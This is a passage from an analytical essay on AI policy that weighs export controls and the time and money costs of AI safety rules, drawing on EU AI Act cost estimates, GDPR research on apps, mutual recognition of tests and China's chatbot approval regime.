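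The race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by its rival's enmity, can represent both effects. In the earlier case, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 gave a safety of 0.5. If controls increase only the lead, to 0.3, safety rises to 0.75. If they also increase enmity to 0.6, safety falls back to 0.5, and any further increase in enmity leaves everyone less safe than before the controls. In this model, controls therefore improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

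The evidence on the lead is mixed. Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in chips, but judging by Kimi K3, its models are much closer. Without the controls they might be closer still. A lead also does good only if it is used to improve safety. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, but no rule holds him to that promise.

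Controls do not seem to make talks impossible, contrary to the strongest form of the critics' claim. The two governments held AI talks in September despite their quarrel over distillation, and Washington proposed the warning channel there. Their presidents met three days after the November rule came out. But controls may be part of the reason the talks have produced nothing that requires either side to show the other its models or data centres. Controls also give Washington something to trade, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. However, Beijing will value a concession only if it expects it to last, and American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2022.

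The damage probably depends on how a government designs its controls as well as on how strict they are. Buyers that expect refusal whatever they do have a reason to smuggle or to build their own, but knowing what evidence would get them a licence gives them a reason to produce it. The United States could start by telling the five countries on its new list, three of which already host large data centres, what they would have to do to come off it.

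## Weighing the time and money that safety rules cost

A government that joins a safety agreement has to impose rules on its own companies, and those companies will ask how much time and money the rules take. Opponents of AI regulation think the rules take too much of both.

### The case against safety rules

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*). *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) called the speech a rebuke to Europe. After his remark about hand-wringing, Vance said the AI future would be won "by building", and he mentioned power plants and chip factories, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also attributed American investment in AI to "an open regulatory environment",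 according to VOA.

Trump put it more bluntly before meeting Xi in September 2026, writing "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", as Roytburg reports. He seems to prefer having the Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecute harm afterwards to approving models beforehand. In Shenzhen that November, he said he did not want to "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). The excerpts IANS saw don't mention any particular rule he meant to withdraw.

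The delay caused by a safety test can cost a developer far more than the test itself. Suppose a new model earns its developer $50 million a month and will be out of date in ten months. If a safety test costs $2 million and delays the release by two months, the developer loses $100 million in sales, 50 times the cost of the test. Users also go without the model for those two months.

Such rules can also favour large companies. A $2 million test costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the kind of testing regime that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments for. Support from these two companies is therefore weak evidence that the rules would be harmless to everyone else. A foreign rival that can skip the test also reaches customers first and can spend the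 income on its next model.

Vance's explanation of American investment is less convincing. The EU's AI Act became law only in 2024, and most of it did not apply until August 2026, so it can't have caused an investment gap that was already wide.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Several companies have released AI products late in the EU, or not at all, and blamed its rules.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
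|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in 180 other countries and territories | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch | A dispute over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, five months after its American launch | Competition law that makes Apple open its devices to rivals |
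| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | Meta's 2024 licence excluded developers based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation |

The delays were real, but safety testing did not cause them. The first two cases concerned data protection and the third concerned competition law. Meta's complaint about its vision models was too general to attribute to one rule.

Companies also had an interest in blaming the rules, because they were lobbying to change them. Apple's explanation has some independent support, since it offered the same features on Macs in the EU from the start, and the competition rules it cited cover iPhones and iPads but not Macs. Even so, Apple chose to hold the features back on iPhones and iPads while it argued with the regulator over what the law required.

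### What the EU AI Act costs, and when it applies

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that developers of these systems would together spend at most €100 million to €500 million a year on compliance, plus about €100 million on verification.

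Those figures depend on companies being able to follow harmonised standards, which are official technical documents that explain how to meet the law. Without them, the Commission expected costs to rise by 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year. It based the percentage on a survey of 44 companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. Two in five gave no figure for the increase, and the average is 34% only if their answers are counted as zero. Among the companies that gave a figure, the average would be about 57%. The total cost would still be under €1 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of the value that the EU's information technology sector adds to the economy.

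Other estimates are much higher. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, put the cost of the Act at €31 billion over five years. The Center had used figures from researchers at CEPS in Brussels, who replied that it had applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI in general and assumed that companies had none of the required safeguards already.

It is also hard to infer a single small company's costs from a sector-wide total. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission first estimated the maximum cost per company at €10,000 and later accepted that several of its cost estimates could be too low.

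All these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk rules have not taken effect. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the present timetable:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025, with an addition in December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
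| AI in products that already have safety rules | August 2028 |

One reason for the postponement was that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU allowed more time without reducing what it demands of high-risk systems.

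The Commission says the amendments could save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of this would come from dropping a duty to train staff about AI, which is unrelated to testing. The Commission assumed this duty would cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000.

Unclear rules may cost companies as much as strict ones. In the Commission's survey, 75% of companies complained of ambiguous requirements or missing guidance, and 52.5% complained of late standards. There is better evidence from medical devices. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new type spent 34% longer in American regulatory review than later ones, a difference of about seven months. The novelty of the technology made little difference, but reviews became shorter once the regulator published objective guidelines. Publishing the test for compliance before a rule takes effect could therefore reduce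 delay without lowering safety requirements.

### What happened to apps under the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, long enough ago for researchers to look for its effects. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the law took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

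The missing apps included ones that people would have wanted. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues explain that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a higher cost of launching prevents some successes as well as failures. Using a model of the market, they estimate that in the long run users lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

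Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no control group and probably overstates the number of apps that left because of the law. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find, since the law covers any company that handles EU residents' data. Google was also changing its own rules at the time. From August 2018, for example, it required developers to build new apps for a recent version of Android.

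A survey of 650 German developers avoids part of this problem because it asked them their reasons. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the effect. It supports the claim that the law reduced the number of apps, but not that it removed a third of them.

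The comparison fits small companies that build hiring or medical software better than it fits frontier developers. A hobbyist whose app earns €500 a year will withdraw it rather than pay a lawyer. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model won't abandon it over a $2 million test, although it may well object to the delay.

### Paying for the same test five times

Some of the cost comes from having a rule at all, and some from having a different one in every country. Suppose a company wants to sell an AI system that reads medical scans in five countries, each of which requires its own $2 million safety test. The company pays 5 × $2 million = $10 million. If the other four accept the first country's test after a $0.2 million review each, it pays $2 million + 4 × $0.2 million = $2.8 million.

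The $7.2 million difference is the cost of duplication. Avoiding duplication can also save time. If each test takes two months and the company has only one team to support them, the fifth country waits ten months. With one test followed by four simultaneous two-week reviews, the wait falls to two and a half months.

To accept the test, the four countries have to believe that the first country's testers are competent, would fail a company from their own country, and would report any later problem. How confident they need to be depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a dangerous flaw would do $500 million of harm in one of the four countries, and that accepting the foreign test saves $1.8 million there, all of which reaches hospitals through lower prices. Accepting the test is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of missing such a flaw by less than 1.8/500, or 0.36 percentage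 points. If acceptance also brings the system three months earlier, and each month is worth $5 million to patients, the limit rises to 16.8/500, or about 3.4 points, so the time saved can justify more risk than the money saved.

Five separate tests give five chances to find a flaw, so the duplicated spending is not entirely wasted. The countries could keep part of this benefit by having two of them run full tests with different methods while the other three review the results. That would cost 2 × $2 million + 3 × $0.2 million = $4.6 million, less than half the original bill.

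Even a common law leaves some duplicated work. All EU members share the AI Act, but each has its own authorities to enforce it, and 57% of the companies in the Commission's survey expected this to cause them difficulties. The Commission calculated that supervising AI systems built on general-purpose models would take at least 117 staff if each member did it separately, and 55 if a single EU office did it.

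Mutual recognition would not have brought Apple's features to European iPhones sooner, because the United States had no equivalent requirement and therefore no certificate for the EU to accept.

### What safety rules can give back

Supporters of testing say it speeds up adoption because customers are more willing to use a system that somebody has checked. Fuelle and Lang argue that businesses want certainty, so governments that want more adoption should invest in testing. The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that the Act and related measures will "strengthen uptake, investment and innovation". Neither source provides measurements, and the Commission is promoting its own law.

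In a 2023 experiment from the University of Basel, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people about AI systems with and without a label showing that an auditor had approved them. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. But the participants only said what they would do, and the Public First poll showed that people often use AI models they say they distrust.

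A government label may not reassure everyone either. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues report in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025) that 82% of American voters thought technology executives could not be trusted to regulate AI themselves. However, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate it. A label probably increases adoption most where the buyer, such as a hospital, could be liable for a mistake and where the assessor already has a good reputation.

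Safety rules can also save time by preventing accidents. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had allegedly withheld information. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, while Cruise's competitor Waymo continued to operate.

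An accident can lead to stricter rules for a whole industry. After the sedative thalidomide harmed thousands of babies, most of them in Europe, the US Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs each year then fell by more than half. Governments don't always respond this way. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, the US government proposed a warning channel but continued to oppose strict regulation.

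A third argument is that careful developers delay releases anyway, so a rule adds only the delay beyond what they would have chosen themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. Anthropic's limited first release of Mythos is a more recent example. As Roytburg points out, Altman's statement that OpenAI has slowed down before also undercuts the industry's usual claim that it is in a race it cannot leave.

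These cases show that some companies will accept a delay without a law. But they may not wait long enough, and their competitors, for whom a law would matter most, may not wait.

### Whether one-sided rules hand the lead to a rival

Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind, but China has required approval for chatbots since August 2023. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could, the company must assess the service's security and register it with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public.

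A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It then puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Testers also try questions from a separate list of forbidden ones, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it ought to answer, which stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

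Getting government approval to release a chatbot in China takes time. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31. OpenAI had needed no government approval to release ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered in China.

Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have come close to the best American ones despite these rules. Compulsory testing before release therefore doesn't necessarily keep a country from catching up, although Chinese companies might have advanced faster without it.

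The two countries worry about different dangers, however, so the comparison does not settle the argument. China's required tests are mostly about political content, discrimination and breaches of the law. They do little to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad. If the United States required long tests for dangerous abilities, American developers would still face a requirement that their Chinese rivals did not.

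Whether they would lose the lead because of that duty depends on what the rule restricts. A test before release can apply to every company that sells in a market, wherever it is based. Chinese and American developers that want European customers both have to obey the AI Act. The domestic company loses ground mainly in other countries, if the rule also delays its sales there. It can keep developing its next model during the test, so a two-month test need not reduce its technical lead by two months.

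Unlike a short test before sale, a limit on training stops the work itself and binds only the companies within a government's reach. A rival that ignores the limit gains as much time as the limit lasts. Trump's and Vance's warnings are therefore more persuasive against a one-sided pause in development than against a pre-sale test, though the two men seldom distinguish between them.

A developer that holds back a model when its competitors don't can give up the chance to be first, as Anthropic did. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and probably had 100 million users within about two months, while Claude did not go on sale until March 2023. Anthropic later became one of the leading developers anyway, but one recovery doesn't prove that a lost lead is always temporary,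 and it won't reassure a government that expects the first superior AI to bring a lasting advantage.

### Which costs an agreement can lower

| Cost | What an agreement between states could do |
|---|---|
| Repeating a test in each country | Remove most of it, if the states trust each other's testers |
| Unclear requirements | Reduce it with one published test, although drafting may take longer |
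| The first test and the wait for its result | Little, beyond sharing methods and questions |
| A fixed cost that weighs on small companies | Remove the part that comes from repetition |
| Sales lost to a rival with no such rule | Reduce it only if the rival joins and complies |
| A rule that only one country wants | Nothing, unless that country drops it or others adopt it |

Allies can achieve the first saving without China, but the saving grows with the number of markets. In the example, a company that sells in two countries would save only $1.8 million. An agreement could raise the company's total costs if it makes states add a test they would not otherwise have required.

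Joint drafting can also cause delays. The AI Act's standards missed their deadlines even though the countries involved already shared a law, and governments with less in common would probably take longer. They could limit the harm from delay by starting with one type of product and letting companies use existing national tests until the common one is ready.

Losing ground to a rival is the hardest drawback of safety rules to reduce, because allies cannot prevent it by agreeing among themselves. A limit on training only avoids this if the rival accepts it too and the others can check that it complies, which also takes time and money. If the rival refuses to join, governments can still decide that a safety test is worth the time and money, as they do with medicines and aircraft, but they should then justify it by the harm it prevents at home.
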